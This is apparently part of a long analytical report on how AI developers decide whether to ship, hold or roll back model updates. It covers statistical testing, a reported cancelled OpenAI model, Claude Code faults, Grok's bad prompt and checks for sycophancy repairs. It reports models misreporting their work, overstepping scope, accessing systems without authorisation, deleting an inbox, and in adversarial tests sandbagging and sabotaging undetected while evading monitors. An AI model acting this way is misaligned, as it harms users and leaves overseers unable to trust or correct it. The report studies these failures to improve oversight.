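Repeated checking may be less of a problem than this suggests. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the team starts with an estimate of how likely an effect is and updates it as data arrive. Checking more often then produces more alarms, but the proportion of alarms that are false need not rise. That may be the more useful guarantee for a team deciding whether to believe an alarm. But it depends on a realistic starting estimate, which is hard to make for a harm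 the developer has never measured.

When an update may have changed a model's character, a false all-clear is worse than a false alarm, which usually means pausing the rollout for a day. A team that keeps checking until the upper bound falls below the margin, and then ships, is exploiting chance in the same way, so the developer should use a sequential bound for that decision too.

### When an expert's warning is enough

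None of these methods helps when an experienced tester says a model feels wrong and nobody has a test for the problem. OpenAI promised in May 2025 that such a warning could stop a launch, but did not say how strong the warning had to be.

Drugs have long been withdrawn on weak evidence of harm. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the best available evidence for 71% of the withdrawals, but for 35% among drugs launched from 2000 to 2008. An earlier study of 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, found randomised evidence behind only eight of the decisions. That study suggests that regulators often applied the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on a product's maker once there is a threat to health.

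The drug studies include only withdrawn drugs, so they can't show how many alarming reports about other drugs turned out to be wrong, or that acting on anecdotes is usually right. Countries also reached different decisions, with 39% of the 462 products withdrawn in only one country. But waiting can also do harm, and the median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years.

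Developers need less evidence to act on a warning before launch than after it, because holding an update takes nothing away from users. Suppose one candidate in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to 70% of faulty candidates and 20% of sound ones. A candidate that testers object to then has a 28% chance of a serious fault, up from 10% before the objection.

Suppose also that three more days of testing would settle the matter. Using the earlier units, the delay costs 75 units if the update is sound. Launching a faulty update and reverting it after five days costs 325 units, made up of 250 in harm and 200 for the reversal, minus 125 in benefits. Delay is worthwhile if

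chance of a fault × 325 > chance it is sound × 75

This holds when the chance of a fault is above about 19%. The developer should launch the update if nobody objects and hold it if the testers object, even though it is still more likely to be sound than faulty.

A vague warning should usually delay the launch for a few days of targeted testing, such as the blind comparison of old and new versions described earlier. It should block the launch if several testers independently describe the same dangerous behaviour, or if the possible harm is severe and nobody can devise a test in time. Even the vague warning OpenAI describes, that HH felt "slightly off", would have justified a short delay.

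### Do strict limits freeze improvement?

If enough guardrails can each block an update, a developer may never ship one. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if an update is harmless and each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of confirming this, the chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or under 11%. Zhang and colleagues also had this difficulty in their experiments on a public dataset of digits, where the non-inferiority rule kept the old model every time, even when further training had improved average accuracy, because they had too little data to rule out harm.

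Strict rules can also slow good updates when the data are adequate. Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose every proposal improved both measures by 4 points. One of the policies that compared each proposal with all earlier versions ended up about 4% behind the policy that compared it with only the latest version, a delay of roughly one update.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for the objection in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*. They studied prediction models that have to adapt as their data change. Their system could retrain the model, alert a person or roll back, and it tried each retrained model on a small share of cases first. They expected the system to beat simpler policies everywhere, but it did not. When retraining took few resources, removing the trial stage, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the results on 11 of 13 data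 streams.

But "cheap" here meant that retraining counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, and all wrong predictions counted as equally bad. Neither is true of a chat assistant. When retraining carried a higher penalty, the cautious system did better on four of the streams than constant retraining, retraining at every sign of change, or doing nothing. The study is a good argument against putting every minor update through a long trial, but it offers little guidance on updates that could seriously hurt someone.

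The developer can avoid blocking many good updates without loosening its margins. With ten guardrails and one success metric, Schultzberg and colleagues would design each test for about 98% power instead of 80%, which gives the update at least an 80% chance of passing them all if it is as good as planned. That takes a little over twice as many users, and a large company has enough for most measures. For harms too rare to measure this way, the developer can use difficult test conversations.

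It should also keep the list of vetoes short. Endorsing delusions, lying about finished work and giving dangerous medical advice belong on the list, but a slightly chattier tone doesn't. The old version should have to meet the same limits. Many users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, so a veto on any loss of warmth could have kept GPT-4o in service even though it was more sycophantic.

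## Who decides whether a better-scoring but worse-behaved model ships?

OpenAI came close to using such a veto on September 28, 2026, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. It was also worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways that made it harder to trust.

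### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

These faults are probably closely related to the model's main improvement. OpenAI wanted a less lazy model, one that keeps working when it meets an obstacle. Jain described the difficulty as finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). For example, when an agent needs a file it can't access, a lazy agent gives up, a good one asks the user, and one that is too persistent finds somebody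 else's saved password.

A benchmark that checks only whether the work got done will reward an agent for using a password without permission. In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, 20 require a permission the agent doesn't have. The old version completes 72 of the 80 permitted tasks and stops to ask on the other 20, so it scores 72. The new version completes 74 of the permitted tasks and gets around the missing permission on 16 of the others, so it scores 90. Only 2 points of that 18-point gain come from doing permitted work better. A developer could score the two groups separately and count a request for permission as the right answer in the second group.

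News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or postponed it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press story, called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company had chosen not to release it. According to Zeff's more specific account, OpenAI would drop this model and work on the safety of future ones, which it expected to be more capable anyway. "Cancelled" seems right, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

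None of these reports included test scores, and OpenAI does not seem to have published any since. The list of recent documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes one for GPT-6.1 Terra but none for GPT-6.1 Astra. Readers had to guess how bad the model was. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, wrote that it had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, under a headline that included the words "lied, cheated". Pearl, working from the same Journal report, thought the model had mostly just made mistakes, and gave OpenAI credit for not shipping a faulty product.

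The missing figures matter because GPT-6 Astra had set a demanding standard. OpenAI had tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the live product, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. If GPT-6.1 Astra had done so in, say, 10% of cases, it would have been clearly worse than its predecessor but still far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which remained available to users. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI cancelled a dangerous model or one that was safer than a model it was already selling.

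### Models that OpenAI shipped with known regressions

OpenAI has released other models after finding that they had got worse at something.

GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a set of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and said the rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests about illicit activity, which it would investigate for future updates. It also noted that the model still beat a GPT-5 version from October 2025. This is weak reassurance, because a developer that can choose which earlier version to compare with will usually find one that makes the update look good.

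OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day GPT-6 Astra launched, reported that the model was better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI argued that these were adversarial tests and that the model broke fewer security and safety restrictions in general. The company also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools. That's a reasonable precaution, although it relies partly on the kind of monitoring that the model had become better at evading.

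GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol are the most awkward comparison, because OpenAI released them on November 17 with a fault that resembles a reason it gave for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

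| Model | What had got worse | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Resistance to some jailbreaks | Shipped it and promised to investigate |
| GPT-6 Astra | How easily monitors can catch misbehaviour | Shipped it with wider monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Honesty about its actions; asking permission | Cancelled it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Mentioning known obstacles; resistance to jailbreaks | Changed when they refuse high-risk requests, then shipped them |

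Smaller models need their own decision. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented two cheaper models in September 2026 and said that similar training methods had brought them GPT-6 Astra's advances, including in alignment. Similar training makes that likely, but the smaller models still need to be tested, because Astra's good results with teenagers, for instance, may not carry over to Luna.

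OpenAI does evaluate the smaller models separately. Its card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) has separate sections on users under 18, mental health and deceptive interactions. It published a further addendum on Luna, dated October 29. Changing a model that soon after launch is normal, but a developer that expects to fix problems in the next update can easily become too relaxed about what it releases in this one.

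### Why OpenAI held one model and shipped the others

Severity is the most obvious explanation for why GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 were treated differently. Overstepping does much more damage when the model also conceals it, because the user doesn't know there is anything to undo. Suppose an old version oversteps in 2% of tasks and hides 10% of those cases, which makes 2 hidden incidents per 1,000 tasks. If an update only raises the share it hides to 30%, there are 6. If the model also oversteps twice as often, there are 12.

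GPT-6.1 Astra had both faults. GPT-6.2 Astra reported its work less fully than GPT-6 Astra but did about as well on most of the alignment tests, particularly those involving agents, so OpenAI may have judged its less complete reporting tolerable. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not explained the difference and the GPT-6.1 Astra figures needed to test it are not public.

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so the same score is weaker evidence of good conduct. After the launch, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that most user feedback was negative and that the model often went beyond what people had asked for. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". Users who write in about a new model are not a random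 sample, but going beyond requests is worryingly close to the scope problem that had helped sink GPT-6.1 Astra.

The stakes are also higher when these models act as agents, because an agent can do damage itself, while a flattering chatbot can only talk someone into a bad decision that the person still has to carry out. Pearl mentions an agent that deleted a Meta AI researcher's entire inbox without permission. This risk may be why the company that launched HH in April 2025 despite its testers' unease took overstepping so seriously in 2026.

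Public pressure probably played some part too. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. According to Beaumont, AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and Altman was due to address OpenAI's developer conference. It would have been a very bad time to announce a model that acted without asking permission. But the launch was only days or weeks away, so OpenAI had to decide around then anyway.

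Cancelling also had fairly little downside. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI already had a better model in development, so users lost nothing they already had and waited seven weeks for an improvement. Commercial pressure favored shipping, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted when OpenAI paused some work that August.

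Whether the developer can undo a release also matters. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and keep, about a week before its planned launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, the company's head of research: "This one can't be deprecated." A developer can remove a faulty model from ChatGPT within a day or so, which makes it easier to justify launching despite doubts. That is a weak justification when the model is an agent, because a rollback won't restore an inbox the agent has deleted.

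OpenAI has not published a rule, fixed in advance, that explains the cancellation. Its treatment of dangerous capabilities is more systematic. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and that this designation led the company to expand safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also held back some large training runs and restarted the main one on August 28, once new requirements were in place. The model reached the Critical level, and OpenAI released it on September 3 with stronger protections. The threshold did not forbid a release, but it defined in advance what kind of result would require the company to act.

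The only standard for behaviour is the "bar" that Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet". OpenAI sensibly requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, but its overview for GPT-6 Astra gave no passing score. OpenAI could, for example, publish a rule that no agent ships if, in more than a stated share of tasks, it takes unauthorised actions without reporting them. Outsiders could then check whether GPT-6.2 Astra had met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

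The cancellation fits OpenAI's May 2025 promise to treat deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other metrics look good. It is the best evidence so far that the company meant it. But it doesn't test the harder half of that promise, which was to stop a launch on testers' impressions alone. Researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had also done badly on alignment tests.

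No developer appears to have publicly reversed an update for overconfidence alone. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that misreports its work often makes the result sound better than it was, but OpenAI classed this as deception. Users rarely notice overconfidence, so it is unlikely to cause a public scandal, and OpenAI's 2025 list of blocking concerns included hallucination but not calibration. An update that led users to trust thousands more wrong answers could therefore well stay in service.

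### Who holds the decision inside a company

OpenAI has not said who made the final decision on either HH or GPT-6.1 Astra. The head of ChatGPT oversaw the HH update, and the team responsible for the model's tone lost the argument. With Astra, researchers raised the concerns and the head of safety systems explained the result to the press. That suggests the safety staff had real influence in 2026, but it doesn't show that they could have stopped the launch if the product side had objected.

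Who decides matters because each team sees different consequences. A product team sees delayed launches and lost customers. A safety team will be blamed if something terrible happens but gets little credit for a harmless model that ships on time. If either decided alone, the product team would probably ship too much and the safety team too little. The behaviour team's weakness is that its objections can be partly a matter of taste.

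One workable division would be this:

| Who | What they know best | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | What users gain, and what a delay costs | Propose a launch, and appeal against a hold |
| Safety team | Rates of severe harm | Block a launch that breaks a limit set beforehand |
| Behaviour team | Flattery, tone, honesty in conversation | Hold a launch for a few days of targeted tests |
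| One named executive | The whole case | Override a hold in writing, except where a severe-harm limit applies |

The important part is that the executive has to override the hold in writing. This takes little effort when the objection is silly, but makes it uncomfortable to dismiss one that might be right. It also creates a record that the company can compare with what happens later. If an executive overrides ten holds and seven of those updates later need repair, the company should listen to its testers more. If none of them need repair, the testers are probably too cautious.

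The weakness is that the executive works for the same company, answers to the same investors, and can change the limits. Staff who depend on that person for promotion may also soften their warnings. Separating the safety team's pay and reporting line from the product launch would help a little, but the team still wouldn't be independent, so outside pressure is useful.

### Who can press from outside

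Outside testers can get a model changed before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, describes one case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access to the model on October 26 and reported preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate filtering systems switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests to help evade screening, whereas earlier models tested in the same way had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch.

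Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was not close to disaster. But the testers found a regression in one layer of protection, and OpenAI fixed it without missing its launch date. Character could be tested the same way. An outside group could have the old and new versions for two weeks, with memory switched on, and look for flattery or false reports of finished work. Its findings would be far more useful if it could publish them on launch day. SecureBio's summary appeared on December 2, two weeks after people had started using the model.

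Governments have mostly indirect power over whether such a model ships. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. In December 2025, a group of attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. These laws are easiest to apply to specific claims. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the world's most "aligned model" is too vague to disprove, but the claim that it went out of scope in 0% of cases on a particular test could be disproved. If an update made a claim like that false and the company kept advertising it, a regulator would have a specific false claim to investigate.

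Courts can obtain evidence that nobody else can. A lawsuit may force a company to hand over internal messages, which could show whether the people testing HH had explicitly warned of sycophancy. But this happens long after the harm, and it may lead companies to write less down, which would make the next bad decision harder to reconstruct. Regulators could make that less likely by treating a documented objection and a reasoned reply as a sign of good practice, even when the decision turned out badly.

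Reporters and independent reviewers work faster. The Journal was the first to report that GPT-6.1 Astra would not be released, and Mowshowitz was comparing GPT-6.2's results with its predecessor's within four days of release. But reporters and reviewers depend on what the company discloses or someone leaks. A developer that quietly drops a bad candidate may never have to explain the decision, so the public cases are a poor guide to how often companies hold a model back.

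### What a public account of a reversal should contain

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 rollback was quite good on the sequence of events and admitted that testers had been uneasy. It left out who decided, what the standard was and exactly which version came back. For GPT-6.1 Astra the company named the faults and gave no measurements. A useful account would include:

- the exact version that the developer withdrew or held, and the one that users have instead;
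- the rate of the bad behaviour in both, and in any older model still on sale, on the same test and with the number of trials;
- the rule that the decision rested on, and whether anyone wrote it down before seeing the results;
- which teams objected, and the role of the person who made the decision;
- how many people used the faulty version, for how long, and what they should now check;
- what a corrected version has to achieve, with the results once it exists.

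When a model is withdrawn, it is easy to forget to tell users what to check. People who have used a flattering chatbot for a week may want to reconsider a decision, and people who have used an agent that misreports its work need to look at what it did. Staff and trial customers who used a model that was later cancelled need the same advice.

Companies have some fair reasons to withhold information. Publishing the test prompts would let developers train on them, and details of a security weakness could help attackers. Naming individual staff would discourage the next person from objecting. Companies can still publish rates and job titles. OpenAI already had suitable tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the October document on GPT-6.1 Terra, includes a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

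The stronger objection is that companies get punished for openness. OpenAI told a newspaper why it was dropping a model and got a headline about lying and cheating, which a company that said nothing would have avoided. Requiring every large developer to report such cancellations would remove much of that disadvantage. Even without that requirement, OpenAI would probably have fared better if it had given figures instead of adjectives, because readers who learn only that a model was "deceptive" will imagine something worse than an agent that sometimes fails to mention a skipped step.

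## When is it better to roll back, change the instructions or retrain?

A developer who decides that an update's behaviour is unacceptable can rewrite the model's instructions, bring back an earlier version or train a corrected one.

| Response | Time to take effect | What it fixes | Side effects | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Hours | The behaviour, wherever the new instructions apply; the cause only if the old instructions were to blame | Can make the model less able | Usually little |
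| Roll back | About a day for GPT-4o in April 2025 | Whatever the update broke, but no older faults | Disrupts work people have adapted to the update | Whatever the update improved |
| Retrain | Usually weeks or longer | The cause, if the developer has found it | Can introduce new faults | Nothing, but they put up with the fault while they wait |

New instructions leave the trained tendency in place. Companies that use a model through the API usually write their own system prompts, so a patch to ChatGPT's prompt doesn't change the model's behavior for their customers.

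Changing the instructions can also fix a problem only partly and make the model worse at other tasks. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried two prompts against sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When a user merely wanted a particular wrong answer, the better prompt cut how often the model gave in from 57.7% to 4.3%. When the user offered an argument for the wrong answer, the rate fell only from 89.7% to 79.2%. The same prompt lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, from 57.0% to 35.9%. A large commercial model would probably lose much less, but a developer should measure the loss before relying on such a prompt.

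The wording of an instruction matters a good deal. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, and they still responded to real evidence.

A rollback is more predictable than new instructions or retraining, because the developer already knows how the old version behaves. But it also brings back the old version's faults. The GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in 2025 still flattered people. If the update also closed a security hole, rolling back reopens it.

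Of the three options, only retraining can remove a trained fault and keep the gains. But finding the cause can take a while. OpenAI had to ban creature words in Codex because GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time it found their cause.

A quick patch to the instructions can limit the harm while a rollback is under way, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. A partial patch also weakens the case for rolling back. In the earlier example, reverting was better if a fix was more than 8 days away. An instruction that removed 30% of the harm would raise that threshold to 20 days. That is a good reason to measure how well the patch works on real conversations, not just on the prompts it was written to fix.

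### The faults in Claude Code

Whether to roll back, change the instructions or retrain depends on where the fault is. In spring 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, were wrong about the cause of the problems they reported. Anthropic traced their complaints to three changes in the product. It had not changed the models' weights, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out, and the API was unaffected.

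On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long for answers that the interface looked frozen. Others soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, so it reverted the change on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change to make idle sessions quicker to resume. The software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made it clear reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd decisions. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

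The last change was an attempt to curb Opus 4.7's tendency to be wordy, which Anthropic says makes the model smarter on hard problems. Anthropic released the model on April 16 with an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. It withdrew the instruction on April 20 because a wider set of tests had shown a 3% drop on one evaluation.

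The drop appeared with both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so switching back would not have helped. Users of Opus 4.6 were also getting worse results because of an instruction written for another model's habit. One bad result among many tests can be chance, but this one appeared in two models and deleting the instruction was easy, so Anthropic was right to act at once.

#### Why the tests missed them

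Anthropic's tests showed that lower effort led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. More testing of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake, because the company had misjudged what people valued.

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and staff use. It occurred only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, which Anthropic called a corner case. But Willison routinely used such sessions: he had 11 open when he read the account, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who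 tested the public version could miss it.

The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing, but the set of evaluations was too narrow. Small drops are also hard to detect. If the 3% means three percentage points, say from 70% of tasks to 67%, a developer needs about 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Running the same tasks on both versions usually reduces that number, but a test with a few hundred tasks would still often miss the drop.

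Users had an advantage in finding the faults because they had long, messy projects and records of what had happened in them. InfoQ describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing the code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms match. The company says that users who sent in reports or posted specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find the faults.

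#### Why they were hard to separate

| Dates in 2026 | Faults in service |
|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Lower default effort |
| March 26–April 6 | Lower default effort and the reasoning bug |
| April 7–9 | The reasoning bug |
| April 10–15 | None of the three |
| April 16–19 | The length limits |

In late March, some users had the lower effort setting, some had the bug, and some had both. Users who had chosen a higher effort and never left a session idle had neither. Together, the two problems looked like a vague, intermittent decline. When Anthropic restored the higher effort on April 7, the bug still made the model forgetful in old sessions, so anyone who judged the fix by the number of complaints could have thought it had failed. On April 16, users received a new model and a new instruction on the same day, so anyone who noticed worse answers would naturally have suspected the model.

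Anthropic has promised to have more staff use the exact public version, run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are for. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period" of limited use before wider release. The broader tests matter most for changes to instructions. Anthropic had already tested the length limits internally for weeks, and a few more weeks of the same evaluations would probably have found nothing.

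### Grok's instructions in July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a worse failure that it traced to instructions. Its chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. On July 8, 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI paused its replies that day. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length. An update late on July 7 had accidentally added a set of obsolete instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours.

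xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three passages:

- one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- one telling it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering;
- one telling it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

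According to xAI, instructions in obsolete code made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and echo hateful views from earlier in a thread. The company removed the code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

ChatGPT's prompt had a similar line in April 2025, about matching the user's vibe. An OpenAI employee at first blamed the prompt for the sycophancy, but the company later attributed it to changes in training. Reading a prompt for suspicious sentences is therefore a poor way to find the cause, and the developer has to remove the sentence and check whether the behavior changes.

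xAI did not publish its test results, so outsiders have to take its word for which passages mattered. There was also another change to consider. eWeek reported that xAI had revised Grok's prompts several times between July 6 and July 8, at one point telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company later deleted that line. The offensive posts appear to have started only after these revisions, and nobody outside xAI can say how much each change contributed. The model's training may have played a part as well, since an instruction to be blunt should not be enough to make a chatbot praise Hitler.

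xAI was clearly right to remove bad instructions, but The Decoder found that the prompt for the newer Grok 4 still permitted politically incorrect statements after xAI had removed that permission from Grok 3's prompt.

Grok 4 then needed its own patches, which Willison documented. When people asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Its system prompt did not tell it to consult Musk, so there was no bad instruction to remove. xAI added instructions against both habits, and later had to amend the one about searching for its own identity. Such patches can handle questions people have already asked, but the habit may return when someone asks a question nobody anticipated.

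### What a developer needs in order to go back

Rolling back is only possible if the developer still has the old model's weights. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and called this a low-cost step. Keeping models in service is much more expensive, because the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models served.

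Restoring the old weights may not bring back the old behaviour. Claude Code got worse without any change to the model's weights, so a developer should save the system prompt, settings and surrounding software with each version of the model, and be able to restore them together.

A rollback also needs spare servers. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers to handle its traffic and has 100 spare. Loading and checking the old version takes two hours. The developer loads it onto the 100 spare servers, moves a tenth of the traffic there, and then converts the 100 servers this frees. The full rollback takes ten rounds, or 20 hours. With 250 spare servers, it takes four rounds, or 8 hours. OpenAI has not said whether capacity slowed its 24-hour rollback. Spare capacity was scarce in spring 2026, when the hourly price of graphics chips on the spot market had risen 48%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic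 confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

Releasing changes one at a time lets a developer undo only the bad one. Three changes released together can be on or off in eight combinations, and the developer may have to test several to find the cause of a problem. Removing one change at a time is a good start, but it can miss a fault that two changes each cause independently. If either of two instructions is enough to make a model curt, removing just one leaves the model curt, and the developer may wrongly conclude that neither is responsible.

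#### Pinned versions

Companies that build on a model need a way to stay on the old version. Providers often offer pinned versions, which have a date in their names and which developers expect never to change. In May 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* announced that the name for the March 25 version now pointed to the May 6 version, and that developers would get the improved model without doing anything.

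Many developers were furious. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one wrote that requests that had taken 20 seconds now took more than five minutes, and others reported worse reasoning and memory. Some replied, correctly, that Google had always reserved the right to change preview models without notice, but a date in a model's name is useless if it doesn't identify a version. Another developer would have preferred that the old name stop working, because a broken app is easier to diagnose than one that quietly behaves differently.

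That thread does not show that the May version was worse for most users, because the people in it chose to complain. But the users it did harm could not switch back to the earlier version themselves. Google released a new version instead of rolling back, and said in June that it had responded to feedback about style and structure in that release.

Chishti and colleagues recommend that companies set their own conditions for adopting an update, such as a pass rate above 95% on database code and no security violations. This works only if the provider keeps the old version available while companies test the new one.

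### Why nobody can recall open weights

When a developer releases a model's weights for download, other people keep copies on their own machines. The developer can take down the download page, publish a corrected model and ask hosting companies to switch, but it cannot delete the copies or force anyone to update. OpenAI warned in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models that attackers could retrain them to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access.

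Changing the instructions doesn't work either, because whoever runs the model chooses its system prompt. A developer of open weights therefore has to do most of its checking before release. Users benefit, though, because nobody can take away the old version if an update turns out to be worse. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o's weights, people who loved the model could have kept using it without a petition, but OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn the sycophantic version.

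### Checking that the reversal worked

The developer should first confirm that users are getting what it meant to restore. One Gemini developer verified the redirect by checking the version name returned with each answer. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found brevity instructions in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic announced the revert. Both accounts may be right, because the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the word limits Anthropic said it had removed.

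Next, the developer can run the prompts that revealed the fault on three versions of the model: the one before the update, the faulty one and the repaired one. The repaired version can be better than the faulty one but still worse than the one before the update.

A repair can also go too far. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving evidence. They tested each model on four sets of questions, and the models gave in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the models also became worse, by at least one measure, at correcting a wrong answer when shown evidence. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 32.9 percentage points less often but also corrected itself 53.7 points less often. Training for both goals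 at once helped, but in 7 of the 16 cases the two still did not both improve.

Larger models may have the same problem. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave models a suggested answer that conflicted with their own and was right half the time. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When it came from a source described as reliable, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. A developer who looked only at the figures for user suggestions could easily mistake Opus's general resistance to changing its answer for honesty.

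A good check therefore measures both kinds of change. These figures are invented:

| | Before the update | Faulty update | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user just objects | 20% | 45% | 8% |
| Corrects a wrong answer when shown evidence | 80% | 85% | 50% |
| Difference | 60 points | 40 points | 42 points |

The difference roughly measures how well a model tells evidence from pressure. By this measure, the repaired model is barely better than the faulty one and much worse than the original, though it would score best of the three on a test of sycophancy alone. The developer should keep working on the repaired model or go back to the original.

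A test for overcorrection has to give the model real evidence. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) has a user suggest the right answer and add "I am not sure", then counts how often the model accepts it. This test is easy to run, but the user gives no evidence for the suggestion, so it partly rewards the deference that the repair should remove. Ma and colleagues gave the model a reference note instead, which is a fairer test.

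A test of whether a repaired model still flatters users should include good work as well as bad. If the model criticises a terrible business plan but is just as hard on an excellent one, the developer has replaced a bias towards praise with a bias towards criticism.

The tests should also include conversations that began under the faulty version. A rollback replaces the model, but the faulty version's answers remain in users' chats and possibly in saved memories about those users. When someone reopens one of these chats, the restored model receives the earlier flattery as part of its input and may continue in the same tone.
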